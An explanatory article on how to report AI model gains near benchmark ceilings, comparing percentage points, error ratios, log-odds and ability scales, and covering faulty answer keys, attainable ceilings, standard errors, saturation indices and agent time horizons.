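# Choosing the scale for reporting AI capability gains near benchmark ceilings

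## What changes when the same gain is put on a different scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, that researchers use to compare AI models. A model's accuracy is the share of items it answers correctly, and its error rate is one minus its accuracy. Developers quote these percentages when they release a model, and independent testers collect them into ranked tables called leaderboards.

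As models improve, their scores on a benchmark approach 100%, and the apparent size of a further gain starts to depend on the scale used to report it. A move from 98% to 99% sounds negligible as a gain of one percentage point but large as a halving of the model's errors. Both descriptions are correct, but a newspaper reader who sees only the first may well conclude that AI has stalled. The choice of scale also matters for AI developers' safety policies, which call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. Whoever applies such a policy needs some way to judge how far a new model has advanced.

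### From answers to scores

A leaderboard is based on a table that the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement calls the response matrix. The table has one row for each model and one column for each item, and each cell records how that model did on that item, often as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Averaging a row gives the model's accuracy, but the average doesn't show which items the model passed.

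Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, keeps a widely read leaderboard called the Intelligence Index. Version 5, from October 2026, combines nine tests into one number. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. One of the nine, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 difficult questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% on it, or about 680 questions right and 320 wrong, and GPT-6 Astra scores 64%.

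A test on which the best model still fails a third of the items can separate strong models from one another, but few tests stay that hard for long. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond, a set of scientific reasoning questions, from its index because the benchmark "has now been saturated". A benchmark is saturated when the top models score near the ceiling and nobody can reliably tell them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires both conditions. It uses the term stagnation when the top models are indistinguishable but well short of the ceiling, since a better kind of model may yet spread the scores out again.

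In a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 showed high or very high saturation. That count is a little high, because the study's index measures how tightly the five best scores cluster and uses the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling. A benchmark on which every model is stuck at a middling score can therefore also rate as saturated. Even so, scores crowd near the ceiling on enough benchmarks that the choice of scale comes up often.

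### The four scales

| Scale | How to compute it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | New accuracy minus old accuracy | How many more items in every hundred does the new model pass? |
| Error ratio | New error rate divided by old error rate | What fraction of the failures remains? |
| Log-odds gain | ln(accuracy ÷ error rate) for the new model, minus the same for the old | How did the odds of a correct answer change? |
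| Ability gain | Difference between two ability estimates from a statistical model of the item results | How much stronger is the new model, after allowing for the difficulty of the items? |

Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. At 90% accuracy the odds are 9, because the model gets nine items right for every one it misses. The natural logarithm (ln) of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so doubling the odds always adds about 0.69 to the log-odds, whether the odds go from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100.

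Ability needs more than two accuracies. The other three scales need nothing else, and three invented gains are enough to show how they differ.

| Accuracy | Percentage points | Error rate | Error ratio | Cut in errors | Odds | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 10 | 50% to 40% | 0.8 | 20% | 1 to 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 10% to 5% | 0.5 | 50% | 9 to 19 | 0.75 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 2% to 1% | 0.5 | 50% | 49 to 99 | 0.70 |

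The gain from 50% to 60% is the largest of the three in percentage points and the smallest on both of the other scales. Both results make sense for someone using the model. Suppose an office gives it 1,000 tasks like those in the benchmark. Going from 50% to 60% means 100 more tasks done, while going from 98% to 99% means only 10 more. But for the employee who has to find and repair the failures, the first gain cuts their number from 500 to 400, which is a fifth less work, and the second cuts it from 20 to 10, which is half the work.

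Gains from 90% to 95% and from 98% to 99% are equal by error ratio, because both halve the errors. They are nearly equal in log-odds, which rise both when errors fall and when correct answers increase. Halving the errors contributes 0.69 to each gain. The extra correct answers add about 0.05 to the first gain but only 0.01 to the second, because accuracy has little room left to grow. Near the ceiling, log-odds and error ratios therefore carry almost the same information, while percentage points give a different comparison, in this case 5 points against 1.

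### Why the mix of items matters

All three scales start from accuracy, which depends on the items the benchmark's makers chose. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) argues that an aggregate score is not an estimate of capability because it depends on the benchmark as well as the system.

CritPt v2 is a set of 70 research-level physics questions. For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts and kept the 40 hard ones. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%, a gap of 11 points. If both models would pass all 30 discarded questions, restoring them would raise the scores to 84% and about 78%. The gap would shrink to roughly 6 points, though neither model had changed. The log-odds gap would also shrink, from about 0.50 to 0.41. The error ratio would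 stay at 0.72, because questions that both models pass add no failures.

That advantage of the error ratio is real but limited, because adding items that both models fail would push the ratio towards 1. Changes in the mix of tests can also change the headline result. The gap between the leader and the best model in the open-weights category (models whose files anyone can download, or will be able to) was 3 points in the index's previous version and is 12 in version 5.

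Ability estimates are meant to avoid this dependence. They come from item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that explain each right or wrong answer by the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the theory began in educational testing, where examiners wanted to compare students who had taken different exams. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) contrasts IRT with accuracy, which treats all items equally. Its IRT model gives each item a difficulty, which is the ability level at which a test-taker passes the item half the time, and a discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises around that level. A language model that passes hard, discriminating items gets more credit than one that passes the same number of easy, uninformative ones.

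The same idea works with whole benchmarks in place of single items. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts model capabilities and benchmark difficulties on a single numerical scale, and the research group Epoch AI uses this approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The approach helps most near a ceiling. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that when scores on a benchmark approach 100%, models with a wide range of abilities get almost the same score. Results on harder benchmarks can still separate those models.

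This is also why the table of three gains has no column for ability. Two accuracies are not enough to determine an ability gain; we also need to know which items the models passed, or how they did on other benchmarks. In the simplest IRT model, which Lewis (2026) compares with chess Elo ratings in *General capability*, a gain in ability adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every item. If all the items were also equally difficult, the log-odds column would show the ability gain. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the log-odds of overall accuracy are at best an approximation to ability.

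### Ranking models and sizing the gaps

The conclusions we can draw from a number depend on the kind of scale it is on. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the standard classification, and three of its types matter here.

An ordinal scale gives only the order of the things it ranks. A classic example is the hardness of minerals, which geologists rank from 1 to 10 on the Mohs scale by seeing which mineral scratches which. Diamond is 10, corundum 9 and topaz 8. *hard headedness* (2014) lists these ranks beside readings on another hardness measure, where topaz is 200, corundum 400 and diamond 1,500. One step in rank is therefore 200 units from topaz to corundum but 1,100 from corundum to diamond.

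On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts of the thing measured, but the zero is a convention. The step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Yet 60 degrees is not twice as hot as 30 (*Measurement in Science*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), because zero Celsius does not mark an absence of temperature. A ratio scale, such as Kelvin, has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. In kelvins, an object at 60 degrees Celsius is only about 10% hotter than one at 30. Length, weight and time are also measured on ratio scales.

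Stevens proposed distinguishing the types of scale by which changes to the numbers leave the scale fit for its purpose. An ordinal scale can undergo any change that keeps the order, but an interval scale can undergo only a change of unit and a shift of the zero, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

The test explains why ranking models on a benchmark is much safer than measuring the gaps between them. Converting accuracy to log-odds keeps the order of the scores but changes the distances between them. Accuracy, error rate and log-odds therefore always put the same model first on a single benchmark, but the choice of measure can change whether the gap between first and second is wider than the gap between second and third. In Lewis's everyday example, one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. The first is probably better at maths, but it would be absurd to call her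 50% better. The ranking requires only that higher scores tend to go with more skill, while the 50% claim requires marks to be strictly proportional to skill, which nobody has shown.

Scales that agree on the order of models on each benchmark can disagree once several benchmarks are averaged. Suppose one model scores 50% and 95% on two tests, and another scores 60% and 88%. The second model has the higher average accuracy (74% to 72.5%) but the lower average log-odds (1.20 to 1.47). The order can change because an average depends on the distances between scores, which differ from scale to scale. Ability estimates can also reorder two models with similar accuracies if one of them earned its score on more discriminating items.

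As plain counts of items, accuracy and error rate are ratio scales, because zero errors means no errors and "half as many failures" is exactly true. These ratios become unreliable when the counts are used to measure skill. Log-odds are zero at 50% accuracy, so a model with log-odds of 4 is not twice as good as one with log-odds of 2. The ECI's zero and unit are also arbitrary. Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150, so the ratio between two ECI scores is meaningless. Epoch AI does treat equal steps on its index as equally impressive, at least in theory, which would make it an interval scale, but Lewis disputes this.

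### The order of work

The choice of scale depends on the claim, so writing out the claim comes before converting any scores. "The new model leaves people fewer mistakes to correct" is about failures, so it calls for an error ratio. "It finishes more of the tasks we give it" calls for percentage points. "It beats its rival on this test" requires only the models' rank order. "Progress has sped up" compares the sizes of gains at different score levels, so it requires a scale on which a step of a given size represents the same gain at every level.

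Faulty questions keep the highest attainable score below 100%. If 1% of a benchmark's official answers were wrong, a perfect model would score 99%, and a gain from 98% to 99% would remove all of the avoidable errors, rather than half of all errors, as in the table above. Every score is also uncertain because a benchmark has a limited number of questions. On the 40-question CritPt subset, a single question is worth 2.5 points.

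Conversions between scales should use unrounded figures. A rise from 98.4% to 98.6% appears in a rounded table as 98% to 99%. The rounded figures give an error ratio of 0.5, but the actual ratio is 0.875, a cut of one eighth. Rounding distorts the ratio little in the middle of the range but a great deal near the top, where the error rate is only a percentage point or two.

The last step is to restate the claim on the other scales and check whether it still holds. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how to do this. The researchers studied a benchmark that tests whether a search model can find another statement of the same maths problem. An AI model wrote the benchmark's matching documents, and the researchers suspected that a search model could score well by learning that style of writing. So they trained two versions of one model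 on equal numbers of examples, one on pairs produced by the benchmark's own procedure and the other on pairs verified by a computer-algebra system.

The version trained in the benchmark's style put the right document first 62.4% of the time on the benchmark's easy tier, against 17.1% for the other version, a lead of 45.3 points. On real duplicates, where the same competition problem was printed in two languages, the scores were 66.3% and 56.5%, a lead of 9.7 points. The share of the benchmark lead that failed to carry over to the real duplicates depends on the scale. It is 78.5% in percentage points and 80.2% in log-odds, where the lead fell from about 2.09 to 0.41. It is 59.0% when the lead is measured as the cut in errors, which fell from 54.6% to 22.4%.

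Habibullah and colleagues can say, without naming a scale, that most of the lead disappears on real problems, because this is true on all three scales. The claim that about four fifths of the lead disappears is true in points and in log-odds but not in errors, so anyone who uses that figure has to say which scale it comes from.

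## Finding the attainable ceiling and the noise in a score

Every wrong answer key or unanswerable question lowers a benchmark's attainable ceiling, the highest score a faultless model could get. If the best models miss only five questions in a hundred and three of those five are faulty, the models can gain at most two more points.

### How many items are faulty

The best-known case is MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020 that covers subjects from history to genetics. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that about 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 88.7% in 2024 and its GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites the same estimate (6.49%) and adds that allowing for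 the errors can change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. It gives a ceiling of about 96% for ArabicMMLU, an Arabic counterpart.

Auditors of harder benchmarks have found many more errors. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 difficult questions across many fields. For *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues had outside experts judge each question and answer, ran several strong models on each question eight times to find suspicious disagreements, and left the final decision to their own reviewers. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The team repaired another 1,143 and couldn't settle the remaining 689. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. The unsettled questions make up 28% of the original exam, so nobody can give the original's ceiling to within a few points.

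FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human checks, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* addressed errors in 42% of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed.

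In coding, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) announced in February that the company was dropping this popular benchmark of software repairs because tests were flawed and answers had leaked into training data. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) had estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

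In the most detailed recent audit, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), faculty members and graduate researchers reviewed the apparent failures of GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, on six physics benchmarks. They attributed each failure to the model, the benchmark or the grader (the program that compares a model's answer with the official one). On the three benchmarks drawn from public exercises, they attributed only 4 of the 152 failures they reviewed to the model. In one case, the grader gave zero for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

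Corrections this large change how capable a model appears. On the physics part of HLE, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, though the higher score covers only the 116 questions retained out of 202. On CritPt, its score rose from 32.3% on 70 questions to 87.5% on the 54 retained. Most of the CritPt increase seems to come from grading, since the model already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited questions under the physicists' own grading, before they repaired any questions.

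On four of the six benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed at every attempt. Removing bad questions from one model's failures tends to raise that model's score, while bad questions that it happened to "pass" stay in the test. A rival that had matched some of the removed answer keys loses those points. On the HLE physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 grew from a quarter of a point to 3 points after the correction, and the selection of questions may account for some of this increase. Similarly, the audit in *Jais 3* can't detect a defect in an item that all of its selected models answer "correctly".

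AI tools now make audits cheap enough to run routinely. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) ran an auditing agent over 168 benchmarks, and it flagged critical problems in more than a quarter of the tasks it examined. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that a five-model audit of 50 complex tasks costs under $15. It also reports 12 defects that one benchmark's makers later confirmed, but cautions that experts still have to review what the tools flag.

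Someone who needs a ceiling but can't run an audit may be able to look one up. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, presents as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Two weeks later, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Epoch AI didn't have enough information to decide on another four benchmarks.

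### What a wrong ceiling does

Suppose an old model scores 93% and a new one scores 95%. With a ceiling of 100%, the error rate falls from 7% to 5%, a cut of 29%. If the attainable ceiling is 97%, 3 points of each error rate are due to the benchmark, and the models' own errors fall from 4% to 2%, a cut of 50%.

The corrected log-odds replace the error rate with the distance to the ceiling, so they equal ln(accuracy ÷ (ceiling − accuracy)). This correction raises the log-odds gain between these two models from 0.36 to 0.71. The table shows the effect of other ceilings on the same pair of scores.

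| Assumed ceiling | Errors left below the ceiling | Cut in errors | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7% to 5% | 29% | 0.36 |
| 98% | 5% to 3% | 40% | 0.53 |
| 97% | 4% to 2% | 50% | 0.71 |
| 96% | 3% to 1% | 67% | 1.12 |
| 95% | 2% to 0% | 100% | infinite |

The percentage-point difference is 2 in every row, so it is the safest of the three scales when the ceiling is unknown but the least informative when it is known. Lowering the ceiling from 97% to 96% adds 17 percentage points to the error reduction, so writers who correct for the ceiling should report the result for a range of plausible ceilings.

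On MMLU, the raw error rate fell from 11.3% for GPT-4o to 9.8% for GPT-4.1, a cut of 13%. If the attainable ceiling is 93.5%, the gap to that ceiling fell from 4.8 to 3.3 percentage points, a cut of 31%. A reader who saw only the raw figures could reasonably have thought there was little progress.

### Scores above the supposed ceiling

Subtracting the share of faulty items from 100% gives a ceiling only if a model fails every faulty item, and models often pass some. Zhai and colleagues point out that a model can gain points by matching a benchmark's wrong keys. It may match them because it saw the answers in training, because it makes the same mistake as the question's author, or by luck. An ambiguous question is easier to pass than one whose key is plainly wrong, since the model may happen to choose the reading the author intended.

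Estimates of a benchmark's ceiling can be far off, as SWE-bench Verified shows. OpenAI reviewed 27.6% of its tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and judged that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests. These flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, which implies a ceiling of at most 84%. An Anthropic model later scored 93.9%. This may be partly because overly strict tests still accept some correct solutions, and a model that saw the original repair in training could reproduce the version the test requires. Tests can also be too lenient. *Every benchmark is broken* describes a programming benchmark whose public test cases let some incorrect solutions through.

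Passes on faulty items are easy to notice when they push a score above the ceiling, because the corrected error rate turns negative. They are harder to notice below it. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, 30 of them faulty, and the same two models pass 930 and 950. If neither passed a faulty item, their errors on the 970 sound items fell from 40 to 20, a cut of 50%. But if only the new model passed faulty items, by matching 10 of the wrong keys, it passed 940 sound items, and the real cut is from 40 to 30, or 25%. This is less than the 29% cut in the uncorrected error rate.

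If an audit has identified the faulty items, it is better to rescore both models on the sound items than to adjust the ceiling. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaner subset. Readers could then see whether a gain remains on the cleaner subset.

### The guessing floor

At the other end of the scale, random answers to four-option questions score 25% on average, a guessing floor that makes weak models look better than they are. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, scored 32.4% on MMLU, and its successor GPT-3 scored 43.9%.

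The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to some share of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. On a four-option test its accuracy is then the known share plus a quarter of the remainder. Solving for the known share gives:

known share = (accuracy − floor) ÷ (1 − floor)

After the correction, GPT-2 scores 10% and GPT-3 scores 25%, and the log-odds gain between them more than doubles, from 0.49 to 1.12. Near the ceiling the correction hardly matters. For the move from 93% to 95%, it changes the log-odds gain from 0.36 to 0.37. The error ratio doesn't change, because the correction divides both error rates by 0.75. Replacing the 1 in the formula with the attainable ceiling accounts for that ceiling as well.

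The formula's assumption is crude. A model that can rule out two of the four options scores 50% on such questions without knowing any of the answers, and a model that favors a plausible wrong option can score below chance. Tests with free-form answers have a floor close to zero, so they don't need the correction.

### How much a score could vary by chance

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation:

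standard error = √(accuracy × error rate ÷ number of items)

GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that Artificial Analysis dropped as saturated, has 198 items. At 95% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 198) = 0.0155, or about 1.5 percentage points. Two standard errors either side gives a range of roughly 92% to 98%, and a range calculated this way covers the true value about 95% of the time. The standard error is smaller than it would be at 50% accuracy (3.6 points), but it is nearly a third of the 5% error rate, so error ratios and log-odds become very uncertain near the top of the scale.

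Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Lee suggests that the differences among recent models' MMLU scores, which range from 88% to 93%, could be random noise. But MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error at 90% is only a quarter of a point, and the choice of questions can't explain a gap of 2 or 3 points. Faulty questions or differences in how developers ran the test might explain it.

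### Comparing models on the same items

When two models answer different questions, the uncertainty in both scores affects the gap between them. If one model gets 184 of 198 questions right (93%) and the other gets 188 of another 198 right (95%), the 2-point gap has a standard error of 2.4 points.

Usually, however, both models take the same test, and most of that noise cancels out because an unusually easy set of questions raises both scores. Items that both models pass or both fail don't show which model is better, so a paired comparison uses only the items where their results differ. The standard error of the gap is roughly the square root of the number of those items, divided by the total number of items on the test. Suppose the newer model passes 5 items that the older one fails, and the older one passes 1 that the newer one fails. The standard error is then about √6 ÷ 198, or 1.2 points,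 half the earlier figure.

If the two models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Six tosses split 5–1 or more unevenly about 22% of the time, so the result above is weak evidence that the newer model is better. A 4–0 split would happen by chance one time in eight. The probability first drops below the customary 5% at 6–0, where it is 3%. A small test near its ceiling may not contain enough disagreements to show which model is better. A paired comparison also needs item-by-item results, which many developers don't publish.

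A model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Epoch AI therefore runs most models on GPQA Diamond 16 times and averages the results, which cuts the run-to-run noise to a quarter. More runs can't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 198 questions.

### Different prompts and tools

Developers who report scores on the same benchmark may have used different prompts or temperatures (the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output). According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, three widely used testing libraries set the temperature to 0, 0.5 and 1. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that one model's average scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across different prompts and temperatures. Epoch AI doesn't consider those differences statistically significant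 on so few questions, and it saw about as much variation without changing the set-up. Whatever its cause, a 6-point spread makes published scores harder to compare.

Larger effects come from the scaffold, the software that operates a model and gives it tools such as a code editor. The Decoder reports that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking. Developers don't always document the scaffold they used. In September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 looked like the best coding model in published results, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) doubted this ranking because the companies had revealed so little about their tools, prompts and methods.

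Epoch AI's checks on GPQA Diamond, which covered one model per company, don't show that developers' own figures are generally inflated. Google reported 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Epoch AI measured 84.8%. Mistral reported 48.6% for Mistral Large, which was lower than Epoch AI's 51.3%. With standard errors of about 2.6 points, either gap could be due to chance. But both parties used the same 198 questions, so much of the noise in that standard error should cancel when their scores are compared. Judging the gaps against the full standard error could therefore miss a real difference of a point or two.

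Adding more questions doesn't reduce the error that comes from the set-up. The only ways to deal with it are to take both scores from one tester who used the same settings, or to treat any gap smaller than the known effect of the settings as unproven.

### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues use standard errors to decide when a benchmark no longer separates the best models. They applied the same method to 60 benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. To see how it works, suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91%.

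1. Take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores: 4 points.
2. Replace the number of questions with its square root, so 400 becomes 20. The purpose is to stop large benchmarks from dominating the results.
3. Using 20 as the number of items, work out the standard error of each score (4.9 and 6.4 points). Square the two, add them and take the square root, which gives 8.0 points for the gap.
4. Divide the gap by its standard error: 4 ÷ 8.0 = 0.50.
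5. Square the result, put a minus sign in front and raise e to that power: e^(−0.25) = 0.78.

An index of 0.7 or more counts as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high, so this benchmark is highly saturated. That result is mostly due to the second step. With all 400 questions in the formula, the standard error of the gap is 1.8 points and the index falls to 0.007, which is very low saturation on the same scale. The difference between the first and fifth models would also be significant in an ordinary test. The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on a setting that the researchers chose by judgement.

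Akhtar and colleagues went through 61 reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks and kept the text-only ones that had clear scoring rules and usable leaderboards and appeared in at least five reports. They then added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A group of 23 researchers recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks and found documented quality problems for 40 of them.

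Of benchmarks less than two years old, 43% are saturated, compared with 55% of those older than five years. That trend isn't statistically significant by itself, but in a regression that included all the properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation index includes the number of questions.

Keeping the test questions private made no measurable difference to saturation. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy doesn't protect a benchmark, since developers learn what kind of questions to expect without seeing them. That is plausible, but only 8 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Expert-curated benchmarks did resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

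The index relies on public leaderboards, which can be out of date or mix scores from different set-ups. It also treats the models' scores as independent, so it misses differences that a paired comparison would detect. It is most useful for identifying benchmarks to examine more closely.

### When to switch to a harder benchmark

At some point a test no longer provides enough information to compare models, and no choice of scale can recover it. A simple check is to count the sound items that the leading model still fails. On a 198-item test with a ceiling of 97%, a faultless model would pass 192 items and a model at 95% would pass 188, so the faultless model could lead by at most four items. When two equally good models differ on four items, all four favour the same model one time in eight. With fewer than six sound failures left, a single run of the test can't show convincingly that any future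 model is better.

Reading the remaining failures is just as useful. If most of them come from errors in the answer key or the grader, as the physicists found on three benchmarks, further gains will mostly reflect how well a model matches the benchmark's mistakes. It is also time to move to another benchmark if the claim changes across the plausible range of ceilings, or if the gain is smaller than the effect of changing the prompt or scaffold.

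A harder version of the same task is often the best replacement. Epoch AI tests models on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models now win more than 90% of games at base difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra wins 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol wins 20% and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models win almost none.

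## Percentage points, error ratios and log-odds

Once a gain is larger than the noise, the right scale for it depends on how people will use the model. An office that pays for finished work, a clinic that has to correct every mistake and a programmer who chains hundreds of steps may each need a different figure from the same two scores.

### Percentage points: how many more tasks get done

A percentage-point difference weights every item equally, so it suits work in which each success adds the same value. If an insurer saves $5 on each claim form that a model completes correctly, a one-point gain saves $50 per 1,000 forms, whether accuracy rose from 50% to 51% or from 98% to 99%.

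Medical statisticians use the same difference to compare treatments, and they often take its reciprocal. This is the number needed to treat, or how many patients have to receive a treatment for one more to benefit. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, describes the difference in its training slides as often the easiest measure to use, partly because it converts into this number. For an AI model, going from 50% to 60% gives one extra success per 10 tasks, and going from 98% to 99% gives one per 100. If the better model costs 3 cents more per task, each extra success costs 30 cents in the first case and $3 in the second.

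A model's point gain on one benchmark is a poor guide to its gain on another. Suppose a new model makes half as many errors as the old one on every benchmark. It gains 20 points where the old model failed 40% of the items, but only 1 point where the old model failed 2%. Similarly, according to the Cochrane slides, risk differences in clinical trials can vary more with patients' initial risk than risk ratios do.

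Percentage points also treat every item as equally valuable, which is a strong assumption. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it has eliminated nearly all its errors, with a system that makes scientific breakthroughs, which would be valuable even if it rarely succeeded. Percentage points understate the value of the autopilot's last gains and of the breakthrough system's first gains.

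### Error ratios: how many failures remain

The blog post *Rethinking evaluation and relative performance* argues for thinking in terms of errors, because errors are what users notice. Cutting the error rate from 4% to 2% halves the mistakes they see, while cutting it from 80% to 78% removes only one in forty.

An error ratio is the right figure when an organisation can cope with only a fixed number of failures. Suppose a clinic's staff have time to correct 20 faulty letters a day. If the model gets 2% of letters wrong, the clinic can give it 1,000 letters a day. If the error rate falls to 1%, the clinic can give it 2,000. Halving the error rate doubles the number of letters the clinic can give the model, whatever the starting rate.

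The error ratio is less informative about money. If each failure costs $100, a fall in the error rate from 2% to 1% saves $1,000 per 1,000 tasks, as does a fall from 40% to 39%. The savings depend on the percentage-point change, while the ratio gives only the share of the original cost that remains. The blog post acknowledges a related weakness. A fall from 40% to 20% and a fall from 2% to 1% both have a ratio of 0.5, although the first prevents 200 failures per 1,000 tasks and the second only 10. Reports that give a ratio therefore also need to give the two scores.

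It also helps to compare models with a trivial method. If 97.5% of the messages in a test are harmless, a program that labels every message harmless has an error rate of 2.5%. A model with a 2% error rate makes only 20% fewer errors than that program, and a model with a 1% error rate makes 60% fewer.

The size of a ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from failures or successes. When accuracy rises from 98% to 99%, failures halve but successes increase by only about 1%.

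### Long chains of steps

Error ratios matter most when a model has to get many steps right in a row. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent and that a single failure ruins the task. The chance of getting n steps right is then pⁿ. To find the length that the model finishes half the time, set pⁿ = 0.5 and take the logarithm of both sides, which gives n × ln p = ln 0.5, so:

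n = ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.5% doubles n, the length of task the model can finish, from about 69 steps to about 138.

| Accuracy per step | Steps finished half the time | Steps finished nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10.5 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

When p is close to 1, ln p is almost exactly minus the error rate, so n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the chain length, and dividing it by ten multiplies the length by ten. Requiring chains to succeed nine times in ten makes them all shorter but leaves these proportions almost unchanged.

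Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) derive the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* and use it to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. For the chain length to double from 1 step to 2, then 4, 8 and 16, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. These gains of 21, 13, 8 and 4 points look like a slowdown.

They then tested how well models carry out long but simple tasks. Each model received a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers. Each turn, it got one of the words and had to add the matching number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of staying correct through 15 turns when it had to answer without first writing out its reasoning.

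In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If each addition were an independent step, the per-step accuracies would be about 99.99% and 99.95%. The models would be only 0.04 percentage points apart, but GPT-5 would make a fifth as many errors per step.

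### The half-life of an AI agent

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies similar reasoning to measurements by the research organisation METR. METR records how long people take to complete software and research tasks, then calculates the task length at which an AI agent (a model that uses tools to act on its own) succeeds half the time. This length is the agent's 50% time horizon.

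Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon would be the half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

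The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. Relative to the 50% horizon, the 80% horizon should be about 1/3 as long, the 90% horizon about 1/7, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. An agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, a steeper drop than the roughly threefold one that a constant failure rate predicts.

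In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord revised his view after seeing a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis fitted a curve in which accumulated risk grows in proportion to tᵏ, where t is the length of the task. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Every AI model had a k below 1, typically about 0.6.

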